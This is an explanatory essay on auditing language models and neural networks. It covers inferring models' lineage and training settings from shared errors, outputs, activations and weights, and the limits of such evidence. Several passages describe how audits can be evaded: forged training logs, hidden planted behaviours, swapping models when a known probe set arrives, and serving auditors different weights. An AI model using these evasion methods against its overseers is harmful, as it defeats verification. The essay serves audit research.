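Refusals don't count as wrong answers. Li used 400 questions from the fifth and sixth of the seven difficulty tiers. GPT-5 and GPT-5-pro both answered 41 of them wrongly and gave the same wrong answer to 23, so their similarity is 23/41, or 0.56. The median similarity was 0 for pairs of models from different developers that had both answered at least ten of the same questions wrongly.

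Li interprets a similarity of at least 0.30 as a sign that two models share the same base weights. Between 0.10 and 0.30, one model may descend from the other, or both from a common ancestor, through further training or distillation. Below 0.10, the models appear to have been trained independently. Li also requires related models to know many of the same facts, and uses the lowest category only for pairs with at least ten shared errors.

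Many of these classifications depend on one or two answers. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro count as related because they gave the same wrong answer to 7 of 69 questions, and one match fewer would have put them below the 0.10 threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 count as independently trained because they matched on 3 of 33, and one more match would have put them above the threshold. The score of 0.89 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 comes from only nine questions, although Anthropic describes 4.1 as an update, which supports the high score.

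Low scores are hard to interpret even with more data. Li tested the method on six pairs that the paper lists as publicly known parents and descendants. Four had at least ten shared errors, and only one of these scored 0.10 or higher. Nvidia's Nemotron 70B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the two correctly answered mostly the same questions about obscure facts, but they gave the same wrong answer to only 1 of 12 questions. According to Li, fine-tuning changed the wording of Nemotron's wrong answers. The six pairs show that the method often misses real descent, although Li describes them as confirming it. They also weaken Li's suggestion that OpenAI trained a new model at each step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, because that suggestion is based on low scores.

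High scores can also be misleading. GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer to 8 of 21 questions, a similarity of 0.38, although different companies built them. Both developers might have trained on text from the same third model, or on web pages with the same errors. The match could also be chance, because Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different developers, and with so few questions some pairs were bound to score highly.

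Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shows why a common source is plausible. It scored between 0.36 and 0.50 with four models from four other developers, and it can't be a fine-tuned version of all four. Li suggests that Baidu trained it on a mixture of other models' outputs. Llama 3.1 70B also scored high with many models, probably because developers often used it to generate synthetic training data. Two models trained on such data could share Llama's mistakes even if neither was derived from the other.

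### Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B

The AI company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base model for it. Parikh found that Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's open model Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. For a typical question, Palmyra's answers were about ten times as likely under Qwen's profile as under the next-best profile. Bruckner had already paired the two models and measured a distance of 0.141 between them, almost exactly the median distance between two halves of one model's answers.

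Shared weights are the simplest explanation for such a close match. Writer has named another company's model, GLM-5.2, as the base for Palmyra X5's successor, so it does build on outside models. But Writer could have trained a different model to imitate Qwen's answers, or both models could have been trained to imitate the same third model. OpenRouter charged for 243 input tokens when Parikh sent Palmyra X5 a one-line question, which suggests that text was added to the prompt, and this may also affect the comparison. A resemblance also can't show which model came first, because the distance is the same in both directions.

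More distant matches in Bruckner's data are unreliable, and a model's closest match at a distance of about 0.3 may not belong to the right family. Cogito v2.1, whose developer started from DeepSeek V3, was closest to three DeepSeek models, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308. But Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter Nemotron, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models, at 0.303, than to any Llama. Across 163 models, the nearest neighbour belonged to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

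Methods designed for identification may do worse still at finding a model's parent. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran LLMmap on 22 derived models, and it ranked the true parent first for only five and in the top three for 11. One likely reason is that Pasquini and colleagues trained LLMmap's network to separate model versions, which may push a fine-tuned model away from its parent.

Checking one suspected parent is easier. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model was fine-tuned from a particular base model. Its positive results were right 90% to 95% of the time, and it detected 80% to 90% of real descendants. The test relies on the assumption that a model is usually more similar to its parent than to unrelated models, which could fail if the models share a teacher. *Stemma* (2026) defines two models as related only if they are the same model or one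 derives from the other, and explicitly excludes models that are only similar in training or performance. Its method needs next-token scores from the suspected parent but only text from the suspected descendant.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model derives from another developer's model by looking for traces of the order of that developer's training data. A trained model retains such traces in what it memorizes. Developers usually shuffle their data at random, so two developers with the same data would almost certainly train on it in different orders. If the suspect model shows traces of one developer's order, shared data can't easily explain the match, and the suspect probably derives from that developer's model. The method requires the tester to know the order.

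### From a name to training attributes

A match with a well-documented model lets an auditor look up its attributes, such as DeepSeek V3.2's 671 billion parameters. Confusing Kimi K2 with K2.5 would do no harm to an estimate of parameter count, since both have about a trillion. Confusing two Qwen models could make the estimate far less accurate, because those on Parikh's list range from 27 billion to 2.4 trillion parameters.

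Developers have published little about how many models were trained. Of Parikh's 94 models, 43 are closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, companies that rarely publish even a parameter count. If we know that a target is GPT-5.5, we still don't know its optimiser or whether OpenAI used dropout. For open models, we can get the size and architecture from the published weights, but we know the optimiser only if the developer reported it.

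The relationship between a model and a known relative affects what we can infer about it. Fine-tuning normally keeps the base model's architecture and size, so if Writer made Palmyra X5 by fine-tuning Qwen3 235B, it probably has about 235 billion parameters. If Writer instead trained another model on Qwen's answers, Palmyra X5 could be any size. In either case, we could not learn the data, optimiser or batch size that Writer used from Alibaba's documentation.

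## What weights and activations reveal that outputs do not

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its outputs, but someone who has only its outputs usually can't recover its weights. The weights therefore contain at least as much information about how the developer trained the model. If $y$ is a training attribute, $w$ stands for the weights and architecture, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the probe set, then

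$$I\big(y;\, f_w(x_1),\dots,f_w(x_n)\big) \le I(y;\, w)$$

where $I$ is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one quantity provides about another.

This inequality limits what a perfect classifier could do. A real classifier can do worse with weights than with outputs, because weights are far more numerous and harder to interpret. Even when weights give better predictions, the outputs may contain the same information.

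### Training choices in 16,000 sets of weights

In *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained about 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen settings. About 3,000 shared one architecture with 92,868 weights, and the rest also varied in architecture. The researchers discarded the networks that failed to learn, listed each remaining network's weights layer by layer in one long row, and trained a convolutional network to predict a setting from that row.

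With the whole row as input, this classifier fairly accurately predicted the training dataset, data augmentation, optimiser, activation function and *initialisation* (the rule for choosing the starting weights). It did poorly only on batch size. Eilertsen and colleagues show their accuracies in charts without giving the numbers, but Dordevic (2023), in *Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability*, puts the accuracy for augmentation at around 80%, where chance is 50%.

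A run of 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, was enough for good predictions. Initialisation was the easiest setting to predict from these weights, followed by the activation function and the optimiser, while the dataset was generally harder.

Kennen-o, which used only outputs, also predicted the activation function better than the optimiser, and batch size worst of the three. But the two experiments differ in many ways.

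| | Outputs (Oh and colleagues) | Weights (Eilertsen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data to identify | Seven subsets of MNIST | Five image collections, including MNIST |
| Optimisers | SGD, Adam, RMSprop | SGD, Adam, RMSprop |
| Learning rate | 0.1 for every network | Random, from 0.0002 to 0.005 |
| Batch sizes | 64, 128, 256 | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Dropout | In half of the networks | In every network |
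| Initialisation | Not varied | Four methods |

The agreement on batch size is useful despite these differences. When batch size is hard to predict from outputs, it may have little effect on the network, or its effect may not appear in the outputs. Batch size was also hard to predict from the weights, which makes the first explanation more likely.

The rankings differ on training data, which was among the easiest attributes to predict from outputs, but the tasks are too different to compare. Eilertsen and colleagues' version would often be trivial with access to a network's outputs, because a classifier that returns "airplane" was not trained on handwritten digits. Dropout can't be compared either, because every network in their study used it.

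The optimiser seems to affect many parts of a network. A linear classifier predicted the optimiser mainly from the *biases* of the convolutional layers, which are constants that units add to their inputs. But in a preliminary experiment, the convolutional classifier did about as well after Eilertsen and colleagues removed the biases and the batch normalisation parameters.

### How a shared starting point makes prediction easier

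*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) introduced a larger collection of 120,000 convolutional networks trained on four image datasets. Simple statistics of the weights predicted a network's accuracy with an $R^2$ above 0.98.

Others used the MNIST part of this collection to predict training settings. In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) trained a network to compress the weights without labels, then predicted the settings from the compressed version. Dordevic trained a transformer to predict each setting directly. The table compares Dordevic's results with those of Schürholt and colleagues, who also tested a linear classifier on the raw weights.

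| Setting | Measure | Linear, raw weights | Compressed weights | Dordevic's transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Accuracy (%) | 76.7 | 66.4 | 99.7 |
| Initialisation | Accuracy (%) | 94.6 | 88.7 | 95.4 |
| Activation function | Accuracy (%) | 88.6 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| Dropout rate | $R^2$ | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Learning rate | $R^2$ | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Share of training data used | $R^2$ | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

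All three methods used the same networks, so the rise from 66.4% to 99.7% for the optimiser comes from better extraction, not more information. Unlike the digit experiment with outputs, this one also covered the dropout rate.

Every network in this collection used the same random seed, so 99.7% is not a realistic estimate for an unknown target. On a second collection with varied seeds, Dordevic's accuracy was 82.8% for the activation function and 63.2% for initialisation. Part of this drop may come from training the transformer on fewer examples (6,500 sets of weights instead of about 189,000). Dordevic did not test the optimiser on the second collection.

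### Different weights, same function

A shared seed probably also reduces the main technical difficulty in working with weights, which is that the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Take a network with two hidden units that computes

$$f(x) = 2\,\sigma(3x) + 5\,\sigma(-x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Swapping the units changes the list of incoming weights from (3, −1) to (−1, 3) and the list of outgoing weights from (2, 5) to (5, 2). The function stays the same, but a classifier that compares the lists position by position will treat the two networks as different. In general, for any permutation matrix $P$, which reorders the units,

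$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_1x + Pb_1) + b_2$$

The units in a layer of 100 can be ordered in 100!, or about $10^{158}$, ways. Networks that start from the same weights are more likely to develop similar units in the same positions, which would make them easier to compare unit by unit.

Researchers deal with this in several ways. They can use statistics that ignore order, such as a layer's mean weight, but these discard information about which units connect to which. They can also train the classifier on shuffled copies of each network. A third option is to represent the network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as connections, and process it with a method whose result doesn't depend on the order of the nodes.

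Transformers have further symmetries. An attention head uses its "query" and "key" matrices only through the product $W_qW_k^{\top}$, and for any invertible matrix $G$,

$$(W_qG)(W_kG^{-\top})^{\top} = W_qW_k^{\top}$$

so infinitely many pairs of matrices do the same job.

In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) designed a graph that accounts for these symmetries. They trained 4,000 small language models on Shakespeare and fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia. Their method identified the fine-tuned models with 86.1% accuracy, while an ordinary neural network given the raw list of weights scored 50.0%, the chance level. An older graph method that handles fewer of the symmetries scored 83.7%, so most of the improvement comes from using a graph at all.

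A second version of the method predicted which individual weights the fine-tuning had changed. It was right 95.2% of the time, compared with about 76% for always answering "unchanged". There is no obvious way to get this information from a model's answers.

These models had at most 5 million parameters, but there is some evidence from larger ones. *WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in a model's training data from its weights, with an average error of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small, two older language models. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that different optimisers leave consistent differences in language models' weights and activations. This suggests that a classifier could predict a language model's optimiser from its weights, though the finding doesn't show how accurately.

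### When outputs work better than weights

Reordering a network's hidden units rearranges its weights but doesn't change its outputs, so a classifier that uses outputs doesn't have to account for the order. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* that this benefit can outweigh the advantage of seeing the weights.

ProbeGen learns its queries together with the classifier, as kennen-io does. Each query is $p_i = G(z_i)$, where $z_i$ is a learned list of numbers and $G$ is a generator that all the queries share. The generator has several layers but no activation functions, which makes the queries less likely to exploit quirks of the reference models.

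They tested it on two kinds of task. In the first, each network stores a single picture by mapping each position to the brightness there, and the classifier has to name the digit or item of clothing in the picture. In the second, it has to rank image classifiers by accuracy. The ranking is scored by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the true order.

| Method | Queries | Digits (%) | Clothing (%) | Accuracy ranking ($\tau$) |
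|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the weights | 0 | 39.8 | 41.8 | 0.719 |
| Graph of the weights | 0 | 92.3 | 72.7 | 0.817 |
| Graph of the weights plus outputs | 128 | 97.6 | 74.5 | 0.885 |
| Outputs, queries learned separately | 128 | 95.5 | 80.8 | 0.889 |
| Outputs, ProbeGen | 128 | 98.4 | 87.7 | 0.932 |

Outputs alone gave better predictions than the graph of the weights on all three tasks. The learned queries explain only part of this advantage. On the clothing task, querying 128 random positions gave 85.6% accuracy, two points below ProbeGen and well above the separately learned queries.

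The choice of tasks also helps explain the result. A network that stores a picture outputs that picture, so 128 queries directly reveal part of it. Accuracy is also measured from a network's answers, and accurate classifiers tend to answer more confidently. A predictor that used only the *entropy* of each answer, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its probabilities, achieved a $\tau$ of 0.877.

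None of Kahana and colleagues' tasks involved predicting the optimiser, which is part of how a network was trained. Their results show that outputs can be a better source than weights for questions about what a network does, but not that outputs are as good as weights for predicting the optimiser or batch size.

### The same fine-tuned models at three levels of access

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) compares weights, activations (the signals passed between a model's layers as it processes text) and outputs more directly, by taking all three from the same models. Rane fine-tuned a small Qwen model 36 times on 18 datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, languages other than English, and creative writing. A classifier then predicted each model's domain after training only on models fine-tuned on other datasets.

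| Access | Correct out of 36 | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15 | 42 | 19 to 64 |
| Activations | 22 | 61 | 42 to 81 |
| Outputs | 23 | 64 | 42 to 86 |

Chance is 20%. Rane predicted the opposite order before running the experiment. The intervals are too wide to establish any order, and outputs beat activations by only one model. The result for outputs was the same when Rane used only the text of the answers, without token probabilities.

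Since the weights determine the outputs, the low score for weights must come from how Rane summarised them. The summary recorded the sizes of the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights but discarded their directions. It also varied with irrelevant settings. When Rane quadrupled the number of added LoRA weights, the weight classifier labelled all five resulting models as medical, but the predictions from outputs didn't change.

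*W2T* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about LoRA weights, which is that the main challenge is decoding the information they contain.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) got much better results from activations than from outputs in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as treating false facts about baking as true or giving risky financial advice.

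They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{ij} - h^{\text{original}}_{ij}\big)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the list of activations in the middle layer at token $j$ of text $i$, and $N$ is 10,000. They then used two tools to interpret the average difference. The first converts it into related words. The second, *steering*, adds a multiple of it to the model's activations as it generates text, which pushes the text towards the subject of the fine-tuning. For one model, which had come to express a love of cats after training only on sequences of numbers, the first tool produced words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

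To measure how much this helped, they asked agents built on GPT-5 to work out what each model's fine-tuning was for. Some agents received the activation results, while others received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts used in the steering experiments. Most agents could also send their own prompts to both the fine-tuned model and the original.

| Evidence | Further prompts allowed | Broad purpose identified (%) | Specific details identified (%) |
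|---|---|---|---|
| Activation results | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Activation results | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Outputs only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

This large gap doesn't prove that the outputs lacked the information. The output-only agent had no reference models to learn from and had to guess which subjects to ask about. Rane's classifier had reference models and got 64% from answers to neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine." Its task was easier, though, because it only had to choose among five domains.

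The traces also depend on how narrow the fine-tuning is. Minder and colleagues argue that when every training example concerns one subject, a model can reduce its error by always favouring that subject. They support this by showing that removing the average difference made models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text during fine-tuning, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace, so the 91% figure is weak evidence about ordinary commercial models.

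### Missing information or poor extraction?

An attribute is absent from the outputs if knowing a model's answers to every possible query would not help predict it. The order of the hidden units is an example, since reordering them changes no answer. Outputs do help predict the optimiser, at least for small digit classifiers. Kennen-o predicted it well above chance, and kennen-io did better.

The existing studies can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from information missing from the outputs, because the studies that predicted the optimiser from weights used different networks from those that predicted it from outputs. Eilertsen and colleagues released their networks, so a fair test is possible. Someone could send the same probe set to all the networks trained on one image collection, then train one classifier on the outputs and another on the weights. If the output classifier's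 accuracy levelled off well below the weight classifier's, even with more queries and more reference models, that would be good evidence that the outputs lack some of the information in the weights.

### Is query access enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than query access. With access to weights, activations and gradients, they can search for failures more effectively, study how the model works internally and fine-tune it to bring out hidden behaviour. The paper also recommends access to information from outside the model, such as training data, code and documentation.

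The best counterargument is that an audit should test the system people use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least query access. Such access provides concrete evidence of how the system behaves, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access, so it is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues recommend.

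Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on questions about training. A training log can record the optimiser, batch size and dropout rate, while a metamodel can only estimate them, and its estimates may fail if the target's training data is unfamiliar. Weights would help an auditor check whether the log is plausible.

But an auditor can't tell from the log or the weights which model a company's customers are using. The company could give the auditor one set of weights and serve another, and the auditor would have to query the public service to find out.

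## What no set of outputs can establish

The metamodel's accuracy gives a lower bound on how much information the outputs contain about training. A low score can't show whether the outputs lack that information or the metamodel failed to extract it.

### What an accuracy figure proves

Take a yes/no attribute such as dropout, and suppose that half the targets have it. Let $P$ be the distribution of output rows from networks trained with dropout, and $Q$ the distribution from networks trained without it. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of rows:

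$$d(P,Q) = \max_A \big|P(A)-Q(A)\big| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_o \big|P(o)-Q(o)\big|$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same row.

The best possible classifier answers "dropout" whenever a row is more likely under $P$ than under $Q$. Its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_o \max\big(P(o),Q(o)\big) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q)$$

*Mimic and Classify* (2018) gives the same result as an error rate, one half minus half the distance. Suppose there are only three possible rows, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under $P$ and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under $Q$. The distance is 0.4, so no classifier can be right more than 70% of the time, however many reference models it learns from.

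Nobody knows $P$ and $Q$ for real networks, so in practice the formula is useful for bounding the distance between them from a classifier's accuracy. If a classifier achieves accuracy $a$, the distance must be at least $2a - 1$. Kennen-o's 94.6% accuracy on dropout therefore gives a lower bound of 0.89, with a margin of error of about 0.03 because Oh and colleagues tested only 1,000 targets. For a yes/no attribute, the share of possible gain also equals $2a - 1$, so it is a lower bound on the distance too.

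The 54.0% score on ensembles implies a distance of at least 0.08 but sets no upper limit, so it would be consistent with a true distance of 0.9. The metamodel scored 62.4% from the rankings alone, which means the distance is at least 0.25.

The distance depends on the collection of networks and on the probe set. Adding queries cannot reduce it, and it would be largest if an investigator could send every possible query. That maximum is the limit on what outputs can establish, and it is below 1 when training with or without the attribute can produce the same function.

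### Rescaled and padded networks

Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its answers unchanged. In networks with ReLU activations, so does rescaling. Take a single unit that computes

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x+1)$$

Multiply the incoming weight and the bias by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, and the unit computes

$$f(x) = 0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(30x+10)$$

Both versions return 8 at $x = 1$ and 0 at $x = -1$, and they agree on every other input, so no query can show whether the largest weight is 3 or 30. An outsider therefore can't confirm that a network's weights stay under a cap, such as the one Hinton and colleagues combined with dropout.

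A developer could also pad a network with a million units whose outgoing weights are all zero, which would raise the parameter count without changing any answer. So outputs can at most establish a minimum size. After training, a developer can merge a batch normalisation layer into the neighbouring weights. The answers might still show that the developer trained with batch normalisation, but not whether the queried network has such a layer.

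These tricks don't mean that outputs say little about weights. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, studied architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before it. They proved that each such architecture has at least one network whose function determines its weights completely, apart from reordering and rescaling. (The proof sets aside a small class of degenerate networks.)

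*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) turned this kind of result into a method. A ReLU network's output is made of linear pieces, with a crease wherever a unit switches on or off. In the example above, the crease is at $x = -1/3$, where the slope jumps from 0 to 6. The position gives the ratio of the bias to the incoming weight. The slope gives the product of the two weights, 2 × 3, but no set of outputs can determine each weight separately.

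In a deeper network, the creases of later units bend where they cross the creases of earlier ones, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two units. Rolnick and Körding found creases by querying points along lines through the input space. They recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, including some trained on MNIST, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. The method requires freely chosen queries and nearly exact numerical outputs, and they acknowledge that adding noise to the outputs stops it from working.

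Some networks have equivalents beyond those produced by reordering and rescaling units. For example, if one unit is off whenever another is on, small changes to the weight between them may not affect any answer. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that almost every architecture has a region of weight settings where the function determines the weights, apart from reordering and rescaling. It also constructs networks that have further equivalents even though no unit is redundant, so removing redundant units doesn't always make the weights unique.

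They also counted the independent ways a network's function can vary. The number is the parameter count minus the number of hidden units, because rescaling removes one degree of freedom per unit. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, so its function can vary in 10 independent ways.

For small ReLU networks with exact outputs, then, the fact that different weights can produce the same outputs creates fairly little uncertainty about the architecture. But these results all concern the weights, and someone who recovered every weight would still have to work out how the developer arrived at them.

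### Behaviour outside the probe set

Phuong and Lampert's theorem assumes that the investigator knows the function throughout a region of inputs. A probe set gives its value at a few points. Consider a function built from three ReLU units:

$$h(x) = 1000\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.4) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.6)\big]$$

Suppose we add units to a network, and their combined contribution to its output is 0 everywhere except between inputs 0.4 and 0.6, where it reaches 100 at 0.5. If the probe set consists of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the modified network gives exactly the same answers as the original. A larger probe set would narrow the gaps between probes but not eliminate them.

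Random queries can support a statistical claim about how often two models differ. Suppose an auditor compares a service with a trusted copy of a model on 100 random inputs and every answer matches. If the two differed on 3% of such inputs, all 100 would match only about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$). The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that they differ on less than 3% of inputs drawn from the same distribution. But the test provides almost no evidence about a behaviour that appears only after a particular rare phrase. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, developers of some models can plant behaviours that nobody can find efficiently by querying.

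Whether a fixed set of queries is enough depends on the attribute. Dropout seems to change a digit classifier's answers to ordinary images in general, so 100 such images are enough to detect it. A small amount of extra training data may change only the answers to related queries. If the query set has none, a negative result can't establish that the developer didn't use the data.

A fixed probe set is also easy to game once it becomes public, because an operator who recognises the queries can send them to a different model. A hidden system prompt can alter the answers too, even if no one intends to deceive. The answers therefore reflect how the service behaves, which may differ from how the model behaves on its own.

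### Different training runs, same model

Suppose two people upload the same photograph and a developer trains on only one of the copies. Training on the other copy would have produced exactly the same model, so no test of the model could show whose upload the developer used.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the problem is much wider than exact duplicates. They study *unlearning*, which means removing a record's influence from a trained model, for example after a legal request. A developer might prove that a record was unlearned with a training log that lists the model's weights at each step and the batch of examples used for each update. A verifier repeats the steps and checks that the weights match to within a small error.

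The argument is that a developer can *forge* such a log. Each update uses the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. The developer replaces every batch in the log that contains the unwanted record with one that lacks the record but gives almost the same update. The log now describes a training run that never used the record, though the recorded weights and the model itself haven't changed.

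Larger batches make this easier. Let $g$ be the weights after an update with a random batch of $b$ examples, $\mu$ the average of $g$ over all such batches, and $\sigma^2$ the total variance of an update based on one example. Then

$$\Pr\big(\lVert g-\mu\rVert \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $b = 1000$, the right-hand side is 0.1, so at least 90% of batches lead to weights within 0.01 of $\mu$. Any two of these batches lead to weights within 0.02 of each other. Thudi and colleagues use this argument to prove that forging is possible for any error above zero, if the developer can choose the batch size and keep drawing new data.

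They then tried it on a small digit classifier, removing one image from the log. For each affected step, they sampled random replacement batches and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged weights were about $10^{-6}$ from the real ones. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies forged logs to a related dispute, in which a developer denies that a record was in the training data.

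The main objection is that a different set of examples has been shown to produce only nearly the same update. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Baluta and colleagues, gives conditions under which no different set could produce exactly the same update, and a verifier can check these conditions efficiently. The conditions held at every checkpoint in their experiments, including ones that the earlier method classed as forgeable. They also found that small errors grow during further training into clear differences between the final models.

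Exact agreement is difficult to demand in practice because computers don't always repeat a calculation exactly. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the results vary when genuine training steps are repeated. For a small digit classifier with batches of 1,000, repeated steps differed by about $10^{-8}$ on the same type of graphics processor and $10^{-7}$ across two types. Thudi and colleagues' best forgeries, on a similar network, therefore had errors about 10 to 100 times larger than these differences.

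When Suliman and colleagues forged whole batches, the errors were at least 10,000 times the noise at two common levels of numerical precision, and at least 100 times the noise at a third, coarser level. When they forged a single image, the error ranged from close to the noise to nearly 100,000 times larger.

A verifier who knows the normal level of noise can catch the existing attacks, but that level is easy to get wrong. In one setting, recomputing an honest log on another processor gave values that differed by $10^{-6}$, so a verifier who allowed only $10^{-8}$ would have rejected the log.

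The critics seem to be right about training logs, at least for now. But all the checks they propose need the intermediate weights and the batches, so they don't help someone who can see only the model's outputs. Proving that a single step is unforgeable also doesn't rule out a completely different sequence of training steps that leads to the same final weights.

Outputs can reveal something about training data even though forging is possible. A forger deliberately searches for batches that match, but ordinary training on different data usually leads to different models, which is why kennen-o could identify the training subset 90.0% of the time. Forging does mean that outputs typical of models trained on certain data don't prove that the developer used that data.

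### Distillation

Distillation creates the same ambiguity without any attempt to deceive. A developer trains a *student* model to copy the outputs of a *teacher*. The student's loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's, including the tiny probabilities for wrong digits that kennen-o relies on.

Suppose the teacher's developer used Adam and dropout, and the student's developer used SGD without dropout. If the student copies the teacher perfectly on the probe set, any metamodel will receive the same outputs from both networks and predict the same attributes for them. Its prediction of the optimiser must then be wrong for at least one network, and so must its prediction about dropout.

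Real students are imperfect copies of their teachers, and their own training may leave traces in their errors. Oh and colleagues' collection contains no distilled networks, so their results don't show whether these traces would be stronger than those of the teacher's training.

An experimenter could test this directly with 500 of the existing digit classifiers trained with dropout and 500 trained without. Each would serve as the teacher for one student trained without dropout, and the students' outputs would go to kennen-o. If kennen-o predicted "dropout" mainly for the students of dropout teachers, it would be detecting the teacher's training. At about five minutes per student, training all 1,000 would take three and a half days on one processor.

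The problem is probably worse for commercial language models than for digit classifiers, because developers often train on text from other companies' models. A metamodel's predictions might then reflect a mixture of how the student and several teachers were trained.

### Base rates

Even if the true distance between the two distributions is 0.89, an individual verdict may be unreliable, because its reliability also depends on how common the attribute is among the targets. The outputs of a single target can't establish how common it is.

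Suppose a metamodel is right 94.6% of the time both for networks with dropout and for networks without it, and that only 5% of targets use dropout. Of 1,000 targets, 50 use dropout and the metamodel correctly flags about 47 of them. It also wrongly flags 5.4% of the other 950, which is about 51. The probability that a "dropout" verdict is right is

$$\frac{0.946 \times 0.05}{0.946 \times 0.05 + 0.054 \times 0.95} \approx 0.48$$

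The metamodel's "no dropout" verdicts would be right 99.7% of the time, but its overall accuracy would be slightly below the 95% that a program would get by always answering "no dropout".

| Targets that use dropout (%) | "Dropout" verdicts that are right (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 95 |
| 20 | 81 |
| 5 | 48 |
| 1 | 15 |

The example assumes equal accuracy for both groups, but Oh and colleagues' 94.6% is an average of the two. The same average could come from 90.0% on networks with dropout and 99.2% on networks without it. If 5% of targets use dropout, a "dropout" verdict would then be right 86% of the time, but only 34% of the time if the two accuracies were swapped. Acting on a verdict therefore requires knowing the error rate for each group.

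An investigator with many targets can estimate the base rate from the number of "dropout" verdicts, provided the metamodel's two accuracies are known and still hold for these targets. With 99 "dropout" verdicts among 1,000 targets, the estimated share that use dropout is (0.099 − 0.054) / 0.892, or about 5%. This estimate could be fairly accurate, but the investigator still couldn't say which of the flagged networks use dropout.

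### Values missing from the list

A metamodel can only predict values that appeared in its training data, so kennen-o will misclassify any optimiser other than SGD, Adam and RMSprop. If 10% of real targets used another optimiser, 71.8% accuracy on the rest would mean 64.6% accuracy overall.

Oh and colleagues advise covering every value one expects to meet. That helps with known optimisers but not with one that a company has kept secret. Adding an "other" category is sensible, but it works only if unlisted optimisers produce unusual outputs, and a private variant of Adam might well produce outputs typical of Adam.

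Some targets have no correct value on the list. A developer might use Adam for most of training and SGD at the end, or increase the batch size halfway through. For a distilled model, "Adam" could be true of the student but leave out the more important fact that its training data came from a teacher.

### Evidence from outside the outputs

Anyone with the weights can settle the questions about the network itself. They can count the parameters, including units that do nothing, check whether any weight exceeds a cap, and look for planted behaviour more directly than by querying. But if two training runs end in the same weights, neither the weights nor the outputs can be used to tell the runs apart.

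A training log can record an optimiser that isn't among any metamodel's options, and it can record that a model was distilled. But the developer writes the log, and a plain list of settings is easy to falsify. Thudi and colleagues therefore conclude that an auditor has to examine the training process, not just the resulting model.

*Proof of learning* makes a training log harder to fake by including intermediate weights, so that a verifier can recompute chosen steps. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) suggests statistical tests on the batches that a developer claims to have used, since batches chosen by a forger may not look like random draws from the data.

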